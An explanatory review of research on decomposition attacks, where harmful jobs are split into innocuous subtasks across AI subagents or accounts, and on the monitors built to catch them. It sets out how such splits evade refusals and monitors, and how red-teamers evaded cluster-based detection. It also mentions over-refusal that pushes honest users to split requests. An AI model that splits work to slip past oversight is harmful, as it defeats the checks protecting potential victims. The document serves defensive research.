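# Telling legitimate from malicious task decomposition in AI agent workflows

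## How agents split work, and what makes a split malicious

Task decomposition means dividing a job into subtasks. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to do work for a user, do this routinely. When a programmer asks for a review of a large piece of software, the agent may have one copy of the model check for security problems and another look for missing tests, then merge the answers. People who misuse AI also divide their jobs, because a model that refuses a harmful request as a whole may accept each piece of it. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how attackers spread the work across several model instances in the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

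A defender who cannot tell legitimate from malicious task decomposition either lets an intruder through or blocks someone who did nothing wrong. Researchers and companies have looked for the difference in the whole plan, links between accounts, the way the work is organised, proof of the user's purpose and authority, and the actions themselves. Some doubt that the traffic holds any usable signal.

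### From goal to assembled result

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a command to search some files. The program running the loop adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again. The text a model reads at each step is called its context, and every model can take only a limited amount.

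*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, using units that are useful for describing any agent. A session is one working conversation from start to finish. A turn starts with a user's prompt and includes everything the agent does until it hands back control. A step is a single model call or tool call. The median session had three turns and 15 model calls. Across 13 million sessions, agents started 87% of the model calls, so users' prompts record little of what the agents did.

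Larger jobs use more than one agent. The orchestrator is the program or model that has the overall goal, divides the work and assigns the parts. In coding tools, it is usually the main agent the user talks to. A subagent is a model instance that receives one part of the job, usually with a fresh and limited context. A workflow is all the steps that serve one overall goal, however many agents carry them out. It may fit inside one session or run over many sessions, accounts and models.

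OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives a typical example. A user asks for a review of a branch, meaning a set of proposed changes to a program. The orchestrator starts three subagents: one looks for security risks, one for gaps in the tests, and one for code that will be hard to maintain. Each opens files and runs searches, producing pages of output in its own context, and then returns a short summary. No subagent writes the full review or sees what the other two found. The orchestrator waits for all three, sorts the findings by category, adds file references and gives the user a single list.

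Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deliberately limits the context each subagent receives. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window, instructions, tools and permissions. It works from those instructions, the task it receives and a few details such as the current folder, and it returns only its result. It can also start subagents of its own. A subagent two levels down that is told to list every login page in a codebase may never receive the user's explanation of what the list is for.

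### Legitimate reasons for splitting

Agents most often split work because their context is limited. OpenAI warns that search results, logs and error messages bury the information that matters, and that a model's work gets worse as its conversation fills with them. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) supports this with experiments in which agents rebuilt entire programs and hidden tests scored the results. On three hard tasks, an agent that periodically started again with an empty conversation made faster early progress, in every comparison, than one that resumed the same long conversation after every stop.

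Parallel work saves time when the parts do not depend on one another. OpenAI gives the example of a document of several million tokens (the word fragments that models read), which Codex can divide among subagents that each return the main points. Splitting work can also save money. OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest sending easy parts, such as a quick scan of many files, to a smaller, cheaper model. Few Copilot workflows did this in June 2026. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the model calls that overlapped within a turn went to the same model.

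Two further reasons to split work, least privilege and confidentiality, come from security practice. Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, for instance, can read files but cannot change them. Subagents can also keep untrusted material, such as a web page that might contain hidden instructions, away from the main agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes subagents that read such material and pass only structured facts to the main agent. For confidentiality, Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own keychain, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, so code inside the machine has no credentials to leak. Similarly, a law firm has reason to remove a client's name from a spreadsheet before a subagent reformats it.

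Least privilege and confidentiality both call for giving each subagent as little information as possible about the overall job. Attackers want to limit that information too, so a subagent's lack of it is weak evidence about whether the split is malicious.

A split can also be innocent without having a good reason. When Lyu and colleagues drew tasks at random, programs built with parallel subagents passed only about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests than those built by a single agent, and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. GitHub says in a post about the command-line version of Copilot that its agent used to hand simple edits to subagents, which repeated searches the main agent had already done or ran into problems with out-of-date file paths. After engineers made the agent more selective about delegating, tool failures per session fell by 23%. Plenty of honest workflows contain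 splits that achieve nothing, so a defender who treats a pointless split as a sign of evasion will flag a lot of software that is just badly designed.

How often splitting happens depends heavily on the tool. Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent delegate on their own initiative. OpenAI's documentation, in a copy from May 2026, restricts Codex to cases where the user asks for subagents, and Lyu and colleagues had to add a sentence of permission to their prompts before Codex would use any. The contrast is starkest in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about large codebases. Two Anthropic models running in Claude Code started at least one subagent in 96.5% and 98.9% of trials. Two Google models running in Gemini CLI, which also offers subagents, did so in 1.1% and 0.3%. The questions were the same and so was the aim. (They also suit delegation unusually well, so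 the high figures are no guide to everyday work.)

Agents commonly split work, though usually on a modest scale, and some users don't know their tool does it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents running at once at some point in a week. In the week they examined, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once, while 28.6% of OpenAI's own staff ran five or more. These figures count parallel threads, not subagents. In the Copilot data, model calls overlapped in about 63% of turns, but usually only a little. Among turns with any overlap, the median turn averaged 1.15 calls at a time. Some developers also write their own specialised subagents. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 450 of them in 131 code repositories, most of which defined one or two.

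### A formal definition, and what it leaves out

Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as follows. Let h be a harmful goal. The attacker turns it into a sequence of requests q₁, q₂, …, qₖ that meets two conditions:

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

Here ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". The requests together are enough to achieve h, but no single request is. In the 582 harmful jobs that Pramod and colleagues started from, k ranged from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

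A request can fall short of the harmful goal and still look harmful. Trying a stolen password does not by itself steal a company's data, but few filters should allow it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition with three conditions. The AI service must refuse a direct request for the whole job. The attacker's own local model must be unable to finish the job without the service. The job must also divide into two or more requests, each of which a stateless classifier (one that sees only that request) should allow. This definition excludes cases in which the attacker did not need the service and cases that a simple filter should have caught.

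Neither definition includes the reason for splitting the work. Suppose we replace h with a harmless goal g, such as a finished review of a program. The subtasks together achieve g, and no subtask achieves g alone. This is true of all useful task decomposition, because if one subtask were enough, the others would be unnecessary. Under the formula, a decomposition is an attack only because its goal belongs to the set of harmful goals. Pramod and colleagues treat that set as unknowable in advance, so any written list of forbidden goals is incomplete. The condition that the service refuses the direct request comes closer to motive, because a refusal gives people something to evade. But a user could meet that condition without ever seeing a refusal, if the tool divided the job before any model read the whole request.

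A company's security team might use an orchestrator to find out how exposed the company is and what it needs to fix. The orchestrator hands out three subtasks: map the servers, check which stored credentials still work, and write a summary. An intruder looking for a way into another company's servers could have an orchestrator hand out the same three subtasks.

Mapping servers and checking credentials are dual-use tasks, meaning that both legitimate and malicious workflows need them. The two workflows form a matched pair because they have the same structure and subtasks and differ only in purpose or authority. The subagent that checks credentials receives account details and server addresses, which may not show who owns the servers or whether the owner agreed to the check. The subagent that writes the summary has even less information, since it receives only a table of findings. The orchestrator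 has the overall goal, but only as the user phrased it, and an intruder could write "our servers" just as an employee would.

### Aim and reason are separate questions

The aim of a workflow is easy to confuse with the reason for splitting it. The aim may be benign or harmful, and the split may serve a function (context, speed, cost, access, secrecy) or be a way to get past a refusal or a monitor. All four combinations occur naturally in the server example.

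| | Split for function | Split for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign aim** | The security team's tool gives each step to a subagent to save time and context. | A researcher with permission to test the servers asks for the steps one by one, because the model refuses the job as a whole. |
| **Harmful aim** | An intruder types a single request, and the tool splits it by default. | An intruder divides the job so that no piece gives the goal away. |

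The researcher in the top right is a victim of over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. Anderson describes the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable as attempts to block any query in the highest-risk domains, and filters that broad will block some legitimate requests. The obvious workaround is to split the request, but this produces the same pattern as an attack, in which a refusal is followed by a series of smaller requests that add up to the refused one.

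The intruder in the bottom left hid nothing and perhaps never learned that subagents were involved. The case can still be a decomposition attack under the formal definitions, because the pieces together achieve a harmful goal that none achieves alone. A monitor that looks for evasion would miss this intruder and flag the researcher, while one that looks for splitting would flag all four cases. Evasion may still be useful evidence if most people who evade also intend harm, but whether they do is an empirical question that we can't settle from the definitions.

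United States banking law has long distinguished identical acts by their purpose. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a federal statute makes it a crime, called structuring, to break up transactions to evade those reports. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the till held has done nothing wrong. Someone who splits $27,000 into three deposits to avoid the reports has committed the offence, even if every dollar came from honest work. Structuring therefore covers the whole right-hand column of the table, where the split is meant to evade detection, whether or not the underlying goal is harmful. In 2019 Congress made the underlying goal matter more by barring the tax authority from seizing money for structuring alone unless the money came from an illegal source or the person was hiding another crime. A defender of AI systems cares a great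 deal about the intruder whose tool splits tasks by default, and hardly at all about the frustrated researcher. The defender can use purpose to tell identical acts apart, as the banking rule does, but should look for a different purpose.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor is a separate system that reads agent traffic and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. Its view is the part of the workflow it can see. A stateless monitor evaluates each message or context alone, so it would assess the credential check without any background. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier messages or contexts, so it could take into account that the same user had mapped the servers an hour before.

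Four numbers measure how well a monitor performs, and all come from a simple count. In an invented example, a monitor reads 1,000 workflows, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Benign** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious cases that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious (80 of 125, or 64%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious, here 10%. If the base rate were lower, precision would fall even with the same recall and false-positive rate.

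Most monitors give each case a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent users. AUC ("area under the curve") measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random malicious case scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two malicious workflows score 9 and 4 and two benign ones score 6 and 2, the malicious workflow scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.

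Pramod and colleagues report a high AUC of 0.95 on their decomposition attacks for monitors that judged the agent's actions. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a company has to pick one, and it can stop or investigate only a small part of its legitimate traffic. The researchers therefore also report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, although a monitor within that limit could still flag almost one in ten benign workflows.

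## The view that checking the whole plan is enough

On this view, harm is a property of the plan. Retrieving customer records and publishing a report to an outside website are both routine tasks, but a plan that does the first and then the second may publish the customer records. A monitor that checks each subtask alone can't detect this, because neither subtask shows how the two are connected. A monitor that reads the whole plan, or every request so far, can check how they are connected.

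Pramod and colleagues express the difference in probabilities. Let h be the harmful goal, mₜ the latest message and τₜ₋₁ everything that came before it. The attacker wants to reach a point where

P(h | mₜ) ≈ 0, but P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) → 1.

The latest message alone gives almost no reason to suspect h, while the full history makes h nearly certain. The first claim has good evidence. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave three guard models (models trained to label text safe or unsafe) isolated subtasks from their benchmark, DecompBench, and the models labelled about 97% of them benign. The second claim is harder to establish, because a monitor with the full history has to catch the attacks without flagging honest workflows.

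### Reading the requests as they accumulate

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, built a stateful monitor for a single conversation, using a small language model with a carefully written prompt. Each time a request arrives, the monitor reads it together with all earlier requests and judges whether they serve a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues later ran nine of these prompts. In their version, the monitor reads the user's requests and the tools' outputs, but not the agent's replies, and rates the likelihood of a harmful goal. It flags the workflow the first time the score reaches a chosen threshold.

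To test the monitor, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called DecomposedHarm. Its 4,634 tasks include jobs for agents, questions to answer and images to generate. The agent jobs started as openly harmful tasks, adapted from an earlier benchmark called AgentHarm. The researchers turned each one into an ordered list of innocuous-looking requests, and people checked the lists. Each list marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. In 479 of the 582 harmful agent jobs, this is the last request. In one job, an early request is for an ordinary-looking email from a company's IT department to its staff. Later requests have the agent collect passwords from the replies and log in with them, and by then a reader with the whole history can recognise phishing.

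The agent part also includes 583 benign jobs, which Pramod and colleagues describe as ordinary multi-step tasks with the same structure. Some begin with nearly the same request as their paired harmful job.

The decomposed attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With the best prompt, the monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%. Chen and colleagues report that it outperformed the reasoning model o3-mini and the guard model Llama Guard 4, while cutting cost by 90% and delay by 50%. The monitor also remained robust when they tried to disguise the attacks.

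The low cost matters because a monitor of this kind rereads all the earlier requests each time a new one arrives. For n requests of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 requests' worth of text. For a job of seven requests, the median in the harmful set, that is 28 requests' worth instead of 7. A small model makes this affordable. Pramod and colleagues found that their sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on decomposition attacks even when run on a model with only 2 billion parameters.

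A defence rate is hard to interpret without its false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues reran the prompts on full agent transcripts with the false-positive rate held to 10% or less. With two of the prompts, one plain and one asking for step-by-step reasoning, the monitor caught 94% and 95% of the harmful jobs. So the result holds with a different monitor model and a stated limit on false alarms. It is less clear that the accumulated history explains the high detection rates, since a monitor given only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.96 for one given the full transcript.

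The reruns also recorded when the flags came. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful act and closes when it carries out the goal. The first flag fell inside the window in at most 14% of harmful workflows with the plain prompt and 26% with the reasoning prompt, mainly because so many flags came too early. Early flags could help stop a job before anyone gets hurt, but when the researchers inspected a sample of them from their monitors, many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Mapping a company's servers is one such step, and in the running example both the security team and the intruder start with it.

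### Checking the plan before any work starts

A sequential monitor has to wait for requests to arrive, but if an orchestrator writes out a plan, a defender can check the plan before any subagent receives its part. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied this for company systems in which an employee makes one ordinary-sounding request and the orchestrator splits it. This is the bottom-left case in the earlier table, where the aim is harmful but nobody designed the split for evasion.

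In one scenario, an employee asks for a live feed of customer account data so the board can see it on personal devices. The orchestrator plans three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them for a dashboard, and publish the dashboard with outside access. Each subtask is normal office work, but together they put personal data on an external service without the approval that company policy requires.

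Ahad and colleagues placed two checks between planning and dispatch, the step where the orchestrator hands out the subtasks. The first is information-flow tracking, which follows data through the plan from the subtask that retrieves it to the one that sends it somewhere. Four fixed rules flag data going to an outside destination, retrieval of more data than the task needs, automatic deployment without human approval, and combinations of personnel fields that could identify someone. The second check is an intent verifier, a language model from a different family than the orchestrator. It reads the whole plan and can return "unsafe" only if it cites the specific policy clause the plan breaks. Otherwise it returns "safe" or "uncertain". They propose blocking a plan automatically when the verifier's confidence exceeds 0.85 and sending less certain cases to a person.

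The tests covered 14 scenarios from finance, information security and human resources. Both subtask filters passed all 42 subtasks. The verifier flagged all ten scenarios that counted as confirmed attacks, and the tracking rules flagged nine of them. Neither flagged any benign plans.

The ten-out-of-ten result is partly circular. A scenario counted as a confirmed attack only if the verifier labeled its plan unsafe, so the verifier could not have missed one. It is fairer to count all 14 requests, because a direct version of each scored as harmful in an earlier step, although the same model produced those scores and served as the verifier. The verifier flagged 10 of the 14 and labeled the other four uncertain. The tracking rules flagged 12, and between them, the two checks flagged 13. That is still a good result for such simple checks, but only four of the verifier's ten unsafe verdicts were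 above 0.85, so the proposed rule would have sent the other six to a person.

Seeing the whole plan did not guarantee a correct verdict. Prompt Guard, a small classifier built to detect hidden instructions, flagged 11 of the 14 attacks but also all eight benign plans. A language model scoring plans against a policy rubric flagged every attack, but it also flagged 5 of 14 rewritten requests that complied with policy. The verifier cleared those five. Having to name a broken policy clause seems to have helped the verifier at least as much as seeing the whole plan.

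Ahad and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that no improvement to subtask classifiers could close the gap. They define a fragmentation score for a plan P with subtasks T₁, T₂, T₃:

FS(P) = 1 − maxᵢ max_c f_c(Tᵢ),

where f_c(Tᵢ) is the harm score that classifier c gives subtask Tᵢ. If every classifier blocks at a threshold τ, the plan gets through exactly when FS(P) > 1 − τ. This follows from the definition, and it describes only the classifiers that produced the scores. It can't rule out a better one. In fact, when the rubric model scored subtasks in isolation, it gave at least one of them 4 out of 5 in 12 of the 14 scenarios, and 4 was the score that counted as harmful for a whole plan. The suspicious subtask was usually the last one, which sent the data out. The rubric model raises too many false alarms to use alone, but its scores suggest that much of the harm in these scenarios was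 visible in a single piece.

### Zero errors in eight plans

The reported false-positive rate of 0% is based on only eight benign plans. The researchers wrote ten benign requests, one for each of ten attack scenarios. Each kept the scenario's business setting but had a permitted scope, such as totals instead of individual records or internal channels instead of outside ones. The orchestrator failed to produce a plan for two of the requests.

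Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial has a side effect. They use the rule of three, under which an event that never occurs in n cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule follows from the probability that a monitor with a true false-positive rate of p makes no errors on n benign cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

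For eight plans the rule gives 3/8, or 37.5%. The approximation is inaccurate for so few plans, and solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05 directly gives 31%. The data are therefore compatible with a verifier that wrongly flags almost a third of benign plans. Adding the five compliant rewrites that the verifier also cleared brings the total to 13 and lowers the limit to about 21%. Before the experiment, the researchers had set a target of at most 40%, and eight benign plans without an error are enough to meet it. To show a rate below 1%, they would need about 300.

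### Following the data while the agents work

Agents may not do what their plan describes. In *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, Wei, Shen and colleagues extend the whole-workflow idea to execution. Their system, MAScope, builds a provenance graph, which records which agents, programs, files and network addresses affected which others, and in what order. The graph combines the agents' messages with the operating system's log of programs started, files opened and data sent. MAScope checks paths through the graph against three policies: the actions should fit the user's instruction, sensitive data should not leave for unauthorised places, and each agent should stay within its role. Wei and colleagues illustrate the system with one case, in which several ordinary-looking steps end with a secret key leaving the machine, but they give no error rates.

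*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, does report numbers. Its system, tested on ten multi-agent attacks, found 76% of the malicious items in the graph, and 96.5% of the items it flagged were malicious. The same model with the same policies, reading the raw logs without a graph, found 21% of the malicious items, and only 23% of its flags were right. This is some of the best evidence that connecting the pieces helps. But because all ten scenarios contained an attack, the test provides little evidence about how the system treats honest users.

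Cai and colleagues also tested the system on a prompt-injection benchmark, in which a hidden instruction tries to redirect the agent. No operating-system logs were available for this test. The system caught 98.6% of the successful attacks and flagged 22.7% of the workflows in which the attack had failed. All of these workflows had been targeted, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic could be quite different. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the missing logs, which a company can collect on its own machines but an outside AI provider usually can't. They acknowledge that collecting these logs also raises privacy problems.

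### Who can read the plan

All of these methods assume a defender who can see the whole workflow. Pramod and colleagues point out that when an orchestrator gives each request to a different subagent, a monitor that watches the subagents separately is no better off than one that reads single messages. They call the orchestrator's own conversation the natural place to watch, since it contains every subtask that the orchestrator sends. But a monitor can read only what its operator controls. In the server example, that depends on who runs what:

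| Who operates the monitor | What the monitor can read |
|---|---|
| A company that runs the orchestrator and all the subagents | The user's request, the plan, all three subtasks and their results |
| The provider of the orchestrator's model only | The request, the plan and whatever the subagents send back |
| The provider of the model that checks credentials | An instruction to test some logins, with account details and server addresses |

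The case for plan checking is strong in the first row, which describes the company systems that Ahad and colleagues had in mind. The company owns the orchestrator, wrote the policies and can ask the employee what the request was for. A provider that sells access to a model may be in the third row. Anyone can run an orchestrator on their own computer with an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, and send only selected subtasks to a stronger commercial model. The attacker in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* has such a local model. If an attacker also uses several accounts, the provider does not even have one conversation in which the requests accumulate.

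Honest users create the same gaps. Someone who follows OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice to send easy parts to cheaper models may well use two providers, neither of which would have the full workflow. A provider could ask customers to submit the plan with each subtask, but an attacker could submit a plan for a different job, and the law firm that removed its client's name before delegating would have to hand over the context it was trying to protect.

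Another difficulty is that the whole plan may not exist before work begins. Ahad and colleagues simulated the agents with prompted models, and every plan had three subtasks, fixed in advance. In working tools, an orchestrator often decides on the next subtask after receiving the last result, and a Claude Code subagent can start subagents of its own. A check before dispatch would cover only the work the orchestrator had planned by then. A sequential monitor can check subtasks as they are added, but it lets work begin before the full set is available to check.

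### When both plans are the same

Suppose the defender does have full access, and the security team and the intruder each start their workflow. Both plans have the same three subtasks, from mapping the servers to writing the summary, so a sequential monitor receives the same requests in both cases. The information-flow rules can't distinguish the plans either, because both send the same data back to the person who asked. The rules could catch a plan that went on to copy files to an outside address, but an intruder can end the workflow at the summary and carry out the rest of the attack by hand.

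If a malicious workflow and a legitimate one give a monitor identical inputs, the monitor is equally likely to flag either. Its recall on such pairs equals its false-positive rate, and its AUC is 0.5. A threshold low enough to stop 80% of the intruders in these pairs also stops 80% of the security teams. A larger model would not change this, nor would a longer history if it is also identical for both.

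The verifier can avoid this problem only when policy forbids the plan for everyone. One of Ahad and colleagues' scenarios is a full inventory of a company's accounts and access rights, which the policy allows only with authorisation. The verifier classified the plan as unsafe, but an authorised employee could make the same request and get the same plan. The benign controls don't test this, because they differ from the attacks in scope or destination. The dashboard request could likewise come from an honest manager who didn't know about the approval rule. In both cases the verifier can usefully flag that the plan needs approval. To find out whether the person behind it is an intruder, the company has to look outside the plan, for instance at who owns the servers and whether the owner agreed to the check.

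## The view that misuse shows when accounts are compared

A provider that receives only some pieces of a job doesn't see the plan, but it sees the traffic of all its customers. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that this traffic can be enough to detect an attack, because the subtasks share features that come from their common goal, and a monitor can find those features by comparing many accounts at once. For example, if an intruder maps servers from one account and tests stolen logins from another, both conversations may concern the same machines.

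Anthropic has already used evidence from separate sessions to identify an attack, the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, but only after the attackers had been at work. Brown and colleagues want to connect such evidence during an attack. Their monitor pools requests from all users, unlike the per-user buffer that some of the same researchers had tested in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025).

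### How the monitor works

When a request arrives, a standard, stateless monitor gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then converts the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, which is roughly the average of the embeddings already in it. If request t has embedding eₜ and the clusters have centres c₁, c₂, and so on, the nearest cluster j* and its similarity rₜ are

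j* = argmaxⱼ (eₜ · cⱼ), rₜ = eₜ · cⱼ*.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so a larger number means a closer match. If rₜ is below the routing threshold τ_route, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster j*, whose centre moves slightly towards the request.

Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without exact duplicates. Most requests get no further check. The system calls a second language model, the cross-context monitor, when a request scores high by itself but not high enough for an immediate refusal. It also calls the monitor when a cluster has built up enough evidence, which means that the k largest scores in its buffer add up to more than a threshold and at least k earlier conversations each exceed a minimum score. The monitor reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier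 conversations, then allows or refuses the request.

Suppose the intruder from the server example now uses three accounts. All the numbers here are invented. The routing threshold is 0.70 and k is 2. A cluster goes to review when its two largest scores add up to at least 1.0 and it has two earlier conversations scoring at least 0.4. A single request needs a score of 0.8 to go to review by itself.

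| Account | Request | Score | Similarity to nearest cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Map these servers | 0.45 | 0.52 | Starts cluster 1 |
| B | Check which of these logins work | 0.60 | 0.78 | Joins cluster 1; only one earlier conversation, so no review |
| C | Fix a spelling mistake on a web page | 0.02 | 0.31 | Starts cluster 2 |
| D | Put the servers and working logins in a table | 0.50 | 0.81 | Joins cluster 1; two earlier conversations, top scores add up to 1.10, so review |

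No request in the table would have triggered a review on its own. Account D's request triggers one because of what accounts A and B sent, and if the cross-context monitor finds a coordinated attack, account D gets the refusal.

The clusters save time, because comparing each new request with every stored conversation would be too slow for live traffic, and regrouping all the conversations for each one would be slower still. For example, if 100,000 conversations were grouped into 2,000 clusters, a new request would need 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

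### Finding attacks in mixed traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues first built a working attack. They used tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The orchestrator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that solved none of ten hard tasks directly. When it could hand disguised subtasks to subagents running a stronger model, GPT-5.2, it solved about 37%. The monitor's only input was the subagents' conversations.

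The researchers then hid attacks in benign traffic, which consisted of recorded runs of coding and web agents. They used 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. At the higher ratio, 272 harmful conversations might be mixed with 27,200 benign ones. They ran 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of benign traffic. The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

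| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | about 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Comparing accounts helps in every row, most clearly in the last two, where it halves the number of innocent conversations refused at the same recall. The improvement is smaller than one might expect from the paper's opening result. In an earlier test, the standard monitor caught only 20% of distributed attacks at modest false-positive rates. It caught 55% to 75% in mixed traffic, which left fewer missed attacks for the stateful monitor to catch. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage narrows as the benign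 background becomes very large, which affects how many flags would be correct at a real provider's base rate.

The detection rate is measured per campaign, while the false-positive rate is measured per conversation. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so a long attack gives the monitor many chances to catch it, and the attacker may still get answers to the other harmful requests. An honest job spread over ten conversations also has ten chances of being refused. At 1.47% each, and assuming the errors are independent, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)¹⁰, or about 14%. For someone whose tool splits work automatically, this 14% is more relevant than the 1.47% rate for a single conversation.

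Brown and colleagues measure time to detection as the number of turns the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. At 100 to 1, with the looser thresholds, the 99th percentile fell from 37.2 turns to 25.4. Part of this drop repeats the gain in recall, because the calculation counts a missed campaign at its full length. The cross-context reviews slowed only about 1% of user requests, and the rest took about as long as with the standard monitor.

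### Two months of attempts to evade it

Six red-teamers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor to find its weaknesses. They made more than 100,000 attack attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They had far more information than a real attacker would, including the suspicion scores and the cluster each request had joined.

An attacker could delay review by making related requests look different enough to land in separate clusters. The final version therefore checks a set of neighbouring clusters instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms about innocent users. Removing duplicates and passing only the most suspicious entries to the cross-context monitor reduced these false alarms.

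To the researchers' surprise, the monitor in this exercise also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from one account after another. It flagged requests more often as related material built up across sessions, while material inside a single conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens. Repetition across accounts therefore seems to provide information that a single long conversation lacks, at least when all the accounts belong to attackers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

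### Comparisons in real traffic

The best public evidence from real customers is older, and comes from a tool that looks for patterns in past conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations with Claude. One model summarises each conversation. The system then embeds and clusters the summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each cluster. An analyst can browse thousands of topics this way without opening a conversation. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

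Clio found misuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one large cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to produce sexually explicit role-play. In both cases, authorised staff investigated the accounts before taking action, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic did not act automatically on clusters alone. Brown and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, refuses requests without waiting for human review.

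Large networks of accounts suit this method. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case, and Anthropic has a separate system that flags possible harms from summaries of interactions. An attack split into half a dozen conversations is closer to the rare case. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, tests a tool called Meerkat on attacks of that size. Meerkat clusters stored conversations and then lets an agent search them, so it does not have to work in real time. It did better than the other monitors, but every method got worse when the benign conversations grew from 20 to 100 times the size of the attack. At 100 times, one version of Meerkat had an average precision of 0.142 on biology misuse, where 1 would mean ranking all the harmful conversations first. A monitor that read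 conversations one at a time scored close to zero.

### Why innocent accounts look alike

A company may give each of its programs a separate API key, the credential that software uses to call a model, so requests from one legitimate project can come through dozens of keys. The security team's subtasks in the server example also share a common goal, and the team could produce the same rows and scores as the intruder in the table above.

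Popular tools can also make the accounts of unrelated people look alike. Thousands of developers may install the same agent template, which sends almost the same instructions for each of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked a privacy team at Imperial College London to study published descriptions of Claude conversation clusters. The team linked one cluster, with high confidence, to the use of a popular open-source project. The cluster grouped unrelated users whose conversations carried text from the same tool. This clue resembled the one that pointed to coordinated abuse in Clio's role-play case, where many accounts shared an identical prompt structure, but here it led to a piece of software.

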